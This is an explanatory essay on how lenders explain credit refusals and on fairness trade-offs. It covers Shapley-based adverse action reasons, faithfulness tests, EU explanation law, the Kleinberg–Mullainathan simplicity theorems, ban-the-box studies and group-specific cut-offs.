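Compared with the typical approved applicant, the refused applicant scores 3.5 points worse because of her short time in the job and 2.5 points worse because of her debts, so the lender would list her time in the job first in its explanation. Compared with the applicant who only just passed, she scores 1 point worse on the job and 2 points worse on debts, so the lender would list debts first, even though both calculations are exact.

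With more complex models, a lender can show that its figures add up exactly to the gap between the applicant and the reference, or average the results over several references. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) argues that neither step proves the lender chose suitable references.

Regulation B also leaves lenders some choice of comparison. Its official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods: a lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues prefer an approved reference close to the threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how she fell short of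 the standard, which a very safe borrower may far exceed.

### Dividing the score with Shapley values

Once the lender has a reference, it must divide the difference in scores among the applicant's characteristics. Subtraction is enough in the simple model above because each characteristic adds its own fixed amount. In a complex model, the effect of one characteristic depends on the others, so subtraction no longer works.

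A common solution adapts Lloyd Shapley's rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In lending, the method starts with the reference applicant's details and replaces them one at a time with the refused applicant's, recording how much the risk score changes at each step. Because the order affects the result, the method repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each detail.

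In symbols, let f be the risk score and m the number of factors. For any set of factors S, let v(S) be the rise in the score when the factors in S take the refused applicant's values and all the others keep the reference values:

v(S) = f(applicant's values for S, reference values for the rest) − f(reference)

The Shapley share of factor j is then

share of j = Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

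The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j. The second is what j adds to the score when it comes after those factors. The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for turning such shares into an adverse action notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the steps are:

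1. Group related inputs into factors that the lender can explain to an applicant. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
2. Choose an approved reference profile.
3. Calculate each factor's share of the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.
4. Rank the factors by share and name the largest ones in the notice.

The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable reference profile, set at the 75th percentile of every input, although it also allows a reference at the approval threshold. Someone who does that well on every input may score far above the threshold, and the profile need not match any real customer.

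How a lender groups the inputs can also change the reasons it gives. Suppose a high card balance, a low credit limit and a short credit history together add 6 points of risk, but only when all three are present. If the lender treats them as three separate factors, each gets 2 points, so the two card inputs total 4. If it first combines balance and limit into one factor called "credit cards", that factor and credit history get 3 points each. A missed payment worth 3.5 points would rank below the card inputs' total in the first calculation and above it in the second.

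*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* warns that lenders can't, in general, find the share of a group of inputs by adding up the individual shares that standard software produces. A lender also can't tell from a large share for credit cards whether a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation is to blame, and each would give the applicant something different to check.

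### When two facts count only together

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which every calculation is correct but the notice leaves out the most useful information. An applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation, a delinquency (a late payment) and several recent inquiries from lenders she applied to. The short history and high utilisation add 4 points to her risk score, but only when they occur together. The delinquency adds 3 points and the inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. In total, she scores 9.5 points worse than the reference applicant.

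The share of high utilisation is the average of what it adds across all the possible orders of switching to the applicant's values. It adds all 4 points in the half of the orders where it switches after credit history, and nothing in the other half, because the combination is not yet complete. Its share is therefore 2 points, and credit history gets 2 by the same reasoning.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the risk score if only this factor is corrected |
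|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, the lender will name the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would remove the combination of the two and lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons would. If the utilisation was high only because a card company had misreported the applicant's balance, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

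There is a good argument for splitting the 4 points. The figures in the last column count the joint effect twice, so they add up to 13.5, although the applicant is only 9.5 points worse than the reference. Someone who wants to know how much each factor is responsible for should avoid this double counting. But an applicant deciding what to fix has a different question, and the last column is the better guide for her.

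Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always work either. Suppose instead that the model adds the 4 points if *either* the history is short or the utilisation is high. Correcting just one would leave the penalty in place, so the last column would show zero for both, and a lender that used that column would never mention the 4-point penalty. The Shapley shares would still be 2 and 2, so an applicant could not tell from them whether correcting one factor would remove the whole penalty or none of it.

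### What a counterfactual explanation would add

A counterfactual explanation would answer her question more directly, although the answer depends on the lender's cutoff. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose score is more than 6 points above the reference. At 9.5, the applicant is over the limit. With lower utilisation she would have scored 5.5 and got the loan. Without the delinquency she would have scored 6.5, and without the inquiries 7, so neither change alone would have been enough. The lender could therefore tell her that lower utilisation would have changed its decision, which the two-reason notice leaves out.

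A stricter lender might refuse anyone above 3.5 points. An applicant who followed the notice's apparent advice and removed both the delinquency and the inquiries would still score 4 and be refused. She would pass if she lowered her utilisation and removed either the delinquency or the inquiries.

Counterfactual explanations also require choosing which change to report. With the limit at 6, either a longer credit history or lower utilisation would have worked, but she can pay off a card much sooner than she can acquire ten years of borrowing history. Górski makes a similar distinction with an applicant who would have been approved at age 50 but not at 55. He could use this fact in a discrimination complaint but can't change his age, whereas he could follow advice to cancel some credit cards.

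Applicants also tend to read more into the advice than the model supports. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses a bank that advises a refused customer to increase her account balance by $10,000. She will assume that a larger increase would work at least as well, and that the advice will still hold two years later, when she has saved the money and is older. Neither has to be true of a complex model. The bank checked only one hypothetical set of details on the day of the refusal, so its explanation can be accurate for that day and still be bad advice for the future.

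### Three tests of faithfulness

Since the same refusal can be explained in several ways, a regulator or auditor would like to test which explanation is most faithful, meaning which most accurately reflects what the model did with that applicant's details. Researchers have proposed many such tests. Most change some of the applicant's details and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Shanklin and colleagues examine three in detail. In the formulas, s is the strength of the model's support for the decision, x is the applicant's details, and "removing" a factor from a loan application means giving it the reference value.

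*Infidelity* applies to explanations that give each factor a number. It treats the numbers as predictions of how far the score will fall when those factors change, and measures the average squared error:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall in s − actual fall in s)²

Lower infidelity is better. If an auditor removes one factor at a time in the example above, the Shapley shares predict falls of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 points. The actual falls are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The squared errors are 4, 4, 0 and 0, so the infidelity, which is their mean, is 2.

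*Sufficiency* applies to a short list of factors, and asks whether they support the decision without help from the rest:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the listed factors kept)

A lower score is again better, because a small drop means that the listed factors account for most of the points. The delinquency and the inquiries alone account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points, so a notice naming them scores 4.

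*Comprehensiveness* tests whether the decision depends on the listed factors:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the listed factors removed)

Here higher is better. Removing the delinquency and the inquiries lowers the score by 5.5.

A second notice could name high utilisation and the delinquency. Keeping only those two factors leaves 3 points, because high utilisation has no effect without the short history, so sufficiency is 6.5, worse than the first notice's 4. Removing them takes away 7 points, so comprehensiveness is 7, better than the first notice's 5.5. An auditor will therefore prefer the first notice if they use sufficiency and the second if they use comprehensiveness.

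Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can contradict each other. They construct a model with four factors whose score is 20 when all are present. Removing one factor lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the factor. They then compare three explanations, labelled X, Y and Z here. For the tests that need a short list, they use the two highest-rated factors in each explanation.

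| Explanation | Numbers given to factors 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Two highest | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Y | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Z | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation X perfectly predicts the effect of removing each factor, so it has zero infidelity. But its top two factors alone produce a score of only 1, so it has the worst sufficiency. Explanation Z looks poor on infidelity because removing factor 3 or factor 4 alone barely changes the score, but removing both lowers it from 20 to 1.

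The table contains all the reversals required for the proof. X scores better than Y on infidelity but worse on sufficiency. X scores better than Z on infidelity but worse on comprehensiveness. Y scores better than Z on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The result does not depend on an erratic model, because adding a factor never lowers this model's score. Nor does it depend on measurement error, because every figure is exact. The proof does not show how often the tests disagree about the notices that real lenders send.

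### How the purpose of a notice narrows the choice

Shanklin and colleagues do not think these contradictions make faithfulness too vague to be worth requiring. They argue that the tests all measure whether an explanation's claim about the model's behaviour is accurate, but rely on different interpretations of that claim. A list of two factors, for example, might mean that those factors were enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on them, and the list alone does not show which. The sensible response is to work out what a particular kind of explanation should claim, given its form, the rules that govern it and its purposes.

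For adverse action notices, this reasoning settles one of the disputed choices fairly well, namely what to compare a refused applicant with. The form of the notice, the first example method in the official interpretation of Regulation B and the aim of helping applicants improve all favour a reference point near the approval threshold. A lender that compares every refused applicant with an ideal borrower would need a good reason.

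It does not settle how to treat joint effects, the choice that decided the worked example. Shapley shares avoid counting the same points twice, but Regulation B does not require lenders to state how much each factor contributed, so it gives them no particular reason to rank factors by their share of responsibility. The aim of helping applicants correct errors is a reason to name the utilisation. The paper does not propose a replacement rule, because the either-or penalty shows that considering one correction at a time can also fail.

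Their analysis also shows why a lender should not evaluate its own notices. They prove that choosing the factors with the largest Shapley shares is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on one test of faithfulness, which measures a kind of correlation between the factors named and the changes in the score. A lender that followed the Wells Fargo procedure and then applied this test would always get the best result, even for the notice that left out the utilisation.

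The draft European standard on bias would at least make providers choose a measure of fairness before they see the results. Regulation B prescribes no single method for selecting reasons, so a lender could try several methods and keep the one that gives the least awkward reasons, unless a regulator asks it to justify the choice.

### What would satisfy European law

European law adds a further difficulty because it requires explanations that are both true and useful to the person who receives them. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared explanation methods with several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that current methods fall short, especially in producing correct explanations and estimating how confident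 one can be in them.

In an interview published by the AI consultancy statworx in February 2025, shortly before the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, Elena Dubovitskaya said she thought companies should give a comprehensible account of the main factors in a decision and their weight, but need not disclose the whole algorithm. Shapley shares have roughly that form, though whether they give the right factors depends on the choices described above.

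More recent work finds a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, identified the properties that the Act's provisions call for and rated explanation methods on them. For Article 86, they rated SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, among the best for faithfulness. Decision trees and Anchors, which explains a decision with a short if-then rule, did best on simplicity. These ratings cover methods in general, so a lender that uses SHAP still has to show that its explanation of a particular refusal is accurate.

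Legal scholars disagree about whether counterfactual explanations, which tell people how different data would have changed the result, would be enough. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, thinks they might be useful in credit scoring, along the lines the Court suggested in its ruling. *An uninterpretable right* argues that they cannot bridge the gap between a statistical inference and a legitimate decision. If a lender truthfully told someone that she would have got the loan with a different postcode, she would know how to change the result, but not why her postcode should count against her.

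Górski develops this objection into a proposal that lenders should have to justify their decisions as well as explain them. He draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people arrive at a conclusion and the reasons they later give for it. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the firing of neurons or a passing mood during deliberation. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply report that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score shouldn't simply report that the score decided the application.

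Górski would accept an explanation from a lender if it set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and joined them in a logical argument that the applicant could challenge. A statement that the lender used AI would not be enough, nor would a formula, a list of weights or the raw output of an explanation method. In studies that Górski cites, lawyers who saw such output, for example a text in which software had highlighted the influential passages, were unsure what to make of it. He considers his standard a proper reading of the existing right in the Consumer Credit Directive, so it would not need a new law.

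*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says an explanation under Article 86 should cover the system's purpose, the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. It says the explanation must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and respond to it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) says the GDPR right covers any evidence that helps a person understand how the decision came about, not only the output of current explanation methods.

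Górski is right that a share of 2.5 points is not an argument, and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs one. But separating the justification from the calculation creates a risk that he does not fully resolve. A loan officer could write a sensible paragraph about high debts, supported by the contract and the law, when the model had refused the applicant because of her postcode. The applicant could then understand and contest every word without addressing the real reason for the refusal. The American rule that reasons must relate to factors actually scored would forbid such a notice, and the Court of Justice likewise requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". A lender that adopts Górski's proposal would therefore still need a faithful explanation of the model to base the justification on.

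He suggests that a large language model could write the justifications from the applicant's file and the output of an explanation method. Because such models sometimes present false information as fact, he would add logical rules, written by experts, for the most common credit decisions. These rules might catch a justification that contradicts the file, but any error in the explanation method's output would still carry over into the justification.

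## Are models that people can understand less fair?

An interpretable model would make refusals much easier for lenders to explain, because they could read the calculation directly. But a simple model is simple because it treats different people alike, and some of the differences it ignores may matter. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proved that, under certain conditions, for any simple rule there is a more complex one that selects better applicants and more members of a disadvantaged group. In experiments on real data, however, small models tend to lose a few points of accuracy but have shown no consistent loss of fairness.

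### Simplifying by averaging people together

Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a college, employer or lender that ranks its applicants and accepts them from the top until it runs out of places. Each applicant has a profile x, a list of relevant facts such as grades, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. The true score f(x) is whatever the organisation cares about, such as the chance of repaying a loan. Two applicants with the same profile have the same true score, whichever group they belong to.

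The groups differ in how common the good profiles are. Write A(x) and D(x) for the number of applicants in each group with profile x. The model assumes that the better the profile, the more group A outnumbers group D:

if f(x) > f(y), then A(x)/D(x) > A(y)/D(y)

The organisation simplifies the true score by sorting people into cells and giving everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Each cell is defined by some facts and leaves out the others, as in "good grades, any essay". Models that drop some of their inputs work this way, and so do decision trees, where each final branch is a cell.

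Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by two measures, efficiency and equity. Efficiency is the average true score of the people accepted, and equity is the share of them who belong to group D. This measure of equity is close to comparing approval rates and does not account for error rates. One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for at least one.

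### Twenty applicants with good grades

Suppose 20 people with good grades apply to a college, 10 from each of two groups. An applicant with a strong essay has a true score of 1.0, and one with a weak essay has 0.6.

| | Strong essays | Weak essays | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Group D | 2 | 8 | 0.68 |
| Everyone | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |

If the college stops reading essays, which is Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example of a simplification, all 20 applicants score 0.8 and the college has to draw lots. On average, half of those it admits will come from group D. But the two people in group D who wrote strong essays can no longer use them to stand out.

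The college could put those two first and leave the other 18 tied. With two places to fill, it would admit both, so efficiency would rise from 0.8 to 1.0 and equity from 50% to 100%.

The college could also consider group membership while still ignoring essays. Everyone in group A would then score 0.92 and everyone in group D 0.68. The college would fill its ten places with all of group A and nobody from group D, so two people with weak essays would get in ahead of two with strong ones. Efficiency would still rise from 0.8 to 0.92, so a college that cared only about ability would have a reason to discriminate. That reason would disappear if it read the essays, because group membership adds no information about ability once the essay is known.

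The table compares these rules with a fourth, which uses the essays but not the group. The figures are averages, with ties broken at random.

| Rule | Efficiency, 2 places | Equity, 2 places | Efficiency, 10 places | Equity, 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and group | 0.80 | 50% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Group D's strong essays first, everyone else tied | 1.00 | 100% | 0.82 | 56% |
| Ignore essays, use group | 0.92 | 0% | 0.92 | 0% |
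| Use essays, ignore group | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 | 20% |

### Why a better rule always exists

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's improvement theorem generalises the second row. If a simple rule averages together people with different true scores, some other rule strictly improves on it.

The proof relies on people whom the simple rule ranks in the wrong place. In a cell that contains both groups and more than one true score, each group has the same profiles, including the best one, because the cell is simple. Members of group D with the best profile have a higher true score than the cell's average, so a new rule can move a few of them into a separate, higher-ranked cell. The organisation then reaches them sooner, which raises both the average true score of the people accepted and group D's share of them.

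The harder case is a rule whose averaged cells each contain only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a person in group A must then have a higher assigned score than a person in group D with the same profile. The new rule moves the person in group D up, the person in group A down, or both to the same place in between, depending on their shared true score.

Improving on a simple model sometimes means changing the rank of only a few of the people with a given profile. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which every such improvement has to separate applicants who share both a profile and a group, for example by lot. A lender that adopted such a rule would give two identical applicants different scores, and the only honest reason it could give the lower-ranked one would be chance.

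### Why a simple rule creates a reason to discriminate

The third row of the table illustrates their other result, the incentive theorem. It covers any rule that ignores group membership and averages together people with different true scores. Splitting the rule's cells by group makes it more efficient and less equitable.

This follows from the assumption about profiles. Within any cell that mixes profiles, group A's members are concentrated in the better ones, so their average is higher than group D's. When the organisation splits the cell by group, group A's part moves up the ranking and group D's part moves down.

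Group membership can be more useful than a fact that affects the true score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this with an example in which applicants qualify if at least two of three yes-or-no facts about them are "yes". Suppose the groups are equally large, and each fact is "yes" for 90% of group A and 10% of group D. An organisation has room for half the applicants and can check only one thing about each. If it accepts everyone whose first fact is "yes", 91% of them will be qualified, compared with 97% if it accepts everyone in group A.

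Real groups rarely differ that much. But a lender that shortens its scorecard could find that group membership, or a close proxy such as postal code, predicts repayment better than one of the facts that determine it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan think the same reasoning applies to human judgement. They compare cells to stereotypes, since a person who stereotypes also puts people who could be told apart into one category and treats them alike.

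### When employers could not see criminal records

Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a real-world analogue, an experiment on "ban the box" laws, which forbid employers to ask about criminal convictions on application forms. Supporters hoped these laws would help Black men, who are more likely to have a conviction. But employers who could no longer see a record might use an applicant's race to guess whether he had one.

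For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. The jobs were entry-level, mostly with shop and restaurant chains. Each pair of applications had one distinctly Black name and one distinctly white name. Agan and Starr also randomly varied whether an applicant had a felony conviction, a one-year gap in employment, or a GED, a certificate that substitutes for a high school diploma.

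Many companies had never asked about convictions, so the laws did not change their forms. Agan and Starr used these companies as a comparison in their working paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016). They measured how the racial gap changed at companies that had to remove the question, then subtracted the change at the comparison companies over the same months.

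While employers could still ask about convictions, they were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. The callback rates at companies that removed the question come from *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

| | Black applicants called back | White applicants called back | Gap |
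|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 points |

White applicants' relative advantage grew from 7%, which was not statistically significant, to 43%. White applicants with convictions got substantially more callbacks than before, while Black applicants with convictions gained much less. Black applicants without convictions got substantially fewer callbacks than before. Like the two people in group D with strong essays, they could no longer show what set them apart.

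In the incentive theorem, the organisation discriminates because it knows the true average of each group. Agan and Starr think the employers in their experiment relied instead on exaggerated impressions of how much conviction rates differ by race. One sign of this is that having a GED made no difference to how employers treated applicants, although, as J-PAL points out, a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does. A model fitted to accurate data would not make that mistake. The experiment is good evidence that hiding a relevant fact can increase discrimination, but not that these employers discriminated for the reason given in the proof.

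It also measured callbacks, not hires, and the laws only delay when employers can ask about criminal records. Employers in New Jersey may check records after the first interview, and those in New York City after a conditional offer. Evidence on employment is mixed. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, re-examines a well-known finding by Doleac and Hansen that the laws led employers to discriminate against minority men. The paper corrects errors in how the original study coded the laws. With those corrections, one national survey still pointed to a similar effect, but a much larger survey showed no significant effect on employment. A research brief from the Cato Institute reports no consistent evidence that the laws changed employment among less-educated Black men.

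Openness can also help some members of a disadvantaged group while harming others. Agan and Starr describe a study by Finlay of US states that put criminal records online. Black people without records did better in those states, but the net effect on young Black men's employment appeared to be negative, because those with records lost more.

### How far the theorems reach

For a lender, the main obstacle to using the improvement theorem is legal, because ranking people by race or sex would normally be direct discrimination. In the example, the college put two people from group D ahead of eight people from group A with equally strong essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow this because institutions may lawfully favour some disadvantaged groups, such as applicants from poor areas, and because lawmakers who ban the use of group membership should know what would be lost. No rule in the example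 can raise both efficiency and equity without using group membership, because strong essays are rarer in group D and any rule that favours such essays lowers the group's share.

Adopting the most accurate model would not help either. The last row of the table is the true score, which cuts group D's share of ten places from 50% to 20%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan discuss a similar case, in which a simple rule is more equitable than the true score for certain numbers of places. They warn against concluding that simple rules are fairer, since another rule beats the simple one on both counts. They are right, but a lender that replaced a crude scorecard with an accurate complex model could still lend to fewer people in group D.

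The theorem also sets no minimum size for the improvement. The proof moves a very small fraction of the applicants, so the better rule might change only one decision in a million.

Finding a better rule is harder than proving that one exists, because the proof starts from everybody's true score, while a lender has to estimate repayment from past loans. It may have had only a handful of borrowers with a particular combination of income, debts and job history, and a complex model can mistake accidents in those few cases for patterns. Machine-learning methods often simplify for this reason, for example by not splitting a branch of a decision tree that contains too few people. Ferry and colleagues describe a later version of the theorem for yes-or-no decisions, in which a program can construct the better model efficiently. For a lender, though, the shortage of data is a bigger obstacle than the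 computing.

The assumption about profiles matters too. It is not enough for group D to have a lower average score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a counterexample with two yes-or-no facts, the first of which has the larger effect on the true score. It is "yes" for 20% of group A and only 16% of group D, which gives group A the higher average overall, 0.182 against 0.174. But of the people whose first fact is "yes", 75% of those in group D also have the second, compared with 40% in group A. Suppose an organisation ignores the second fact and looks at group membership:

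| Average true score | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| First fact is "yes" | 0.720 | 0.825 |
| First fact is "no" | 0.047 | 0.050 |

Group D is now ahead in both rows. Adding group membership to the simple rule would help the disadvantaged group, and no other rule strictly improves on the result. A lender would therefore have to check how advantages are distributed in a real population to know whether the theorems apply to it.

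Many credit scorecards fall outside the proofs for a different reason. A scorecard adds up points, and the total may differ from the average true score of the people who receive it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to such sums. If a lender instead replaced each total with the actual repayment rate of the people who had it, and the score ignored group membership, a more general version of the improvement theorem would apply.

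Finally, the model assumes that the true score is available. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, points out that organisations often train models on a convenient stand-in for what they care about, which may be less valid for some groups than for others. The British medical school whose program learned from biased admission decisions had this problem, and a more accurate model would only have copied the bias more closely.

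### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. One objection is that banning complex models can only narrow the choice, so the best remaining model can't fit the training data better than the best model overall, though it may fit equally well.

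Data rarely single out one best model. Fazelpour, who cites Rudin on this point, defines a set of accurate models, containing every model h whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest possible:

accurate models = { h : error(h) ≤ lowest error + ε }

Models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best can still differ greatly in how fair they are and how easy they are to understand. If one of them is a short scorecard, a lender that chooses it gives up at most that margin. Fazelpour concludes that nobody should assume in advance that an interpretable model will perform worse. On this view, a lender that wants to use a black box should first look for an interpretable model that performs as well.

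With a scorecard, the applicant and the auditor can see the calculation that decided the case. A short post-hoc explanation of a complex model will sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would have to be as complicated as the model. A lender using a scorecard would still have to choose whom to compare a refused applicant with, and that choice can change the order of the reasons even in a very simple model. But if the lender named an input that the model never used, anyone who read the scorecard would notice.

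Fazelpour adds that a model's accuracy is not the same as the quality of the decisions people make with it. A loan officer who can follow a scorecard might spot that it has counted the same debt twice, and a slightly less accurate model could then lead to better lending.

Rudin's argument is compatible with the improvement theorem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a complex rule can do better than a simple one by some amount, however small, and Rudin's argument still holds if the simple rule does slightly worse. The two conflict only if the difference is large, which has to be measured case by case.

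A lender needs a model that is accurate, interpretable and fair. Some accurate models might be interpretable and others fair, without any being both. One compromise is a hybrid, which uses an interpretable model for some applicants and a complex one for the rest. The interpretable decisions may then go mostly to one group, a concern that helped motivate *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026).

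### What experiments have found

In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) measured what is lost by using very small decision trees on three public datasets that researchers often use to test fairness methods.

| Dataset | People | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending within two years | Race |
| Adult | 30,162 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
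| German | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Aged 25 or under, and over 25 |

Their program searches for the most accurate decision tree that has at most three levels of questions and keeps the gap between groups below a chosen limit. They compared these trees with complex models, including neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. To make the complex models fairer, they applied three existing methods, one that adjusts the data, one that adjusts the training and one that adjusts the final decisions.

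Jo and colleagues compared these different kinds of models by counting the numbers each one needs to make a prediction. A tree with two levels of questions needs 7, while their random forest for the COMPAS data needed 59,126.

When the gap between groups was the same, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the small tree on people who were not in the training data. In the German credit data, a random forest beat a two-level tree by an average of 6 points. In the COMPAS data, a neural network led by about 3 points. These results agree with the direction of the improvement theorem, since a complex model was more accurate at an equal level of fairness.

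However, the small trees consistently reached gaps close to zero, which the complex models rarely did. In the COMPAS data, the two-level trees had results with gaps below 15 points, and the neural network had none.

The reason was probably the search method, not the size of the trees. Jo and colleagues' program requires every tree to meet the limit on the gap in training, while the methods they applied to the complex models did not guarantee this. A complex model trained under an equally strict limit might reach the same gaps.

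A poor model can also easily have a small gap. The trees for the COMPAS data had gaps of 0 to 25 points and were 55% to 68% accurate. An accuracy of 55% is little better than giving every defendant the same answer, which would leave no gap.

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from limited computation. The program often failed to find the best three-level tree within three hours, and Jo and colleagues had to train it on only 2,700 people from the Adult data. Better searches might narrow the 4.2-point difference.

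Another way to simplify a model is to give it fewer inputs. Ferry and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the number of inputs and measured each group's approval rate and how its qualified members were treated. Using fewer inputs sometimes made the model fairer and sometimes less fair, depending on how closely the inputs, the protected characteristic and the outcome were related in the data. Where the protected characteristic was even moderately linked to the outcome, including it as an input made the model much less fair.

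*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2022), by Caroline Wang, Rudin and colleagues, used records from Florida and Kentucky and found that several interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as complex ones. This result supports Rudin's argument, but Jo and colleagues note that the comparison used standard models without any method for making them fairer. According to Ferry and colleagues, the study also found that such methods often require transformations that people can't interpret.

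Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, tried to keep the fairness correction readable. They took methods that transform people's details with a neural network, and restricted the network so that it has to return a correction to each original input:

corrected details = original details + correction

A lender using this method could report, for example, that the system had treated an applicant's two years in a job as three.

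They applied the restriction to four existing fairness methods and compared each restricted version with the ordinary one, using COMPAS, Adult, bank marketing records and American law students' records. They trained each pair of models 100 times to find good settings, then compared their fairness on 15 separate portions of the data.

Almost none of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in fairness. The exception was one method for ranking law students, with ethnicity as the protected characteristic. There the interpretable version was significantly fairer on one measure and significantly less fair on another. These results suggest that any general loss of fairness from using interpretable versions is small, though they do not prove that the versions are equally fair.

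This is a narrower kind of interpretability than a scorecard offers. People can read the correction, but nobody can follow by hand how the neural network computes it. The experiment therefore does not test Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems, which concern rules that ignore differences between people. Cerrato and colleagues also found that corrections to the same input often differed between models in size and even in direction. An applicant could read exactly how the lender had adjusted her details, even though another model trained for the same purpose might have adjusted them in the opposite direction.

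## Can discrimination be corrected without using protected characteristics?

Suppose a lender wants to raise its adverse impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.80, which takes 24 more approvals in group B. It could accept lower scores from that group. It could use group data to build the model but not to score applicants. Or it could build many models without group data and pick one with a smaller gap. All three corrections use the protected characteristic at some point, because the lender has to measure the gap between groups to shrink it. Accepting lower scores from group B is the easiest correction to explain to an applicant, but also the hardest to defend in court.

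### A lower cut-off for group B

The lender approves everyone who scores at least 620. Suppose 30 people in group A and 24 in group B score between 600 and 619.

| Cut-off | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 for everyone | 360 (60%) | 168 (42%) | 0.70 |
| 600 for everyone | 390 (65%) | 192 (48%) | 0.74 |
| 620 for A, 600 for B | 360 (60%) | 192 (48%) | 0.80 |

Lowering the cut-off for everyone does not reach the target because it also approves more applicants from group A. Lowering it for group B alone reaches the target exactly, but an applicant with a score of 610 then gets a loan only if she belongs to group B.

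Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that setting a separate cut-off for each group is the most accurate way to narrow a gap in approval rates between groups, provided the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. Once the lender has decided how many people to approve in each group, it does best by approving those most likely to repay, which means using one cut-off per group. Any other rule with the same approval rates would reject some of these people and approve others in their own group who are less likely to repay.

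The lender could also reach 0.80 by refusing more people in group A. Two extra refusals there raise the ratio about as much as one extra approval in group B, so the lender would have to refuse 45 people it now accepts. Lipton and colleagues' procedure compares such changes by how much each narrows the gap relative to the accuracy lost.

A decision made with separate cut-offs for each group has a short, faithful explanation. For example, an applicant in group A was refused because they scored 610 and needed 620, but they would have needed only 600 in group B. Lipton and colleagues consider this clarity an advantage because policymakers can debate a 20-point difference more easily than a technical setting in a training program.

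A notice telling a rejected applicant that her group affected the decision would also come close to admitting direct discrimination. Two people with the same score of 610 have what *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) calls "identical credit-risk factors", so only their group explains the different decisions. The lender could mention only her debts, which did lower her score, but then she would not learn that her group made the difference, which is the most important fact for a discrimination claim.

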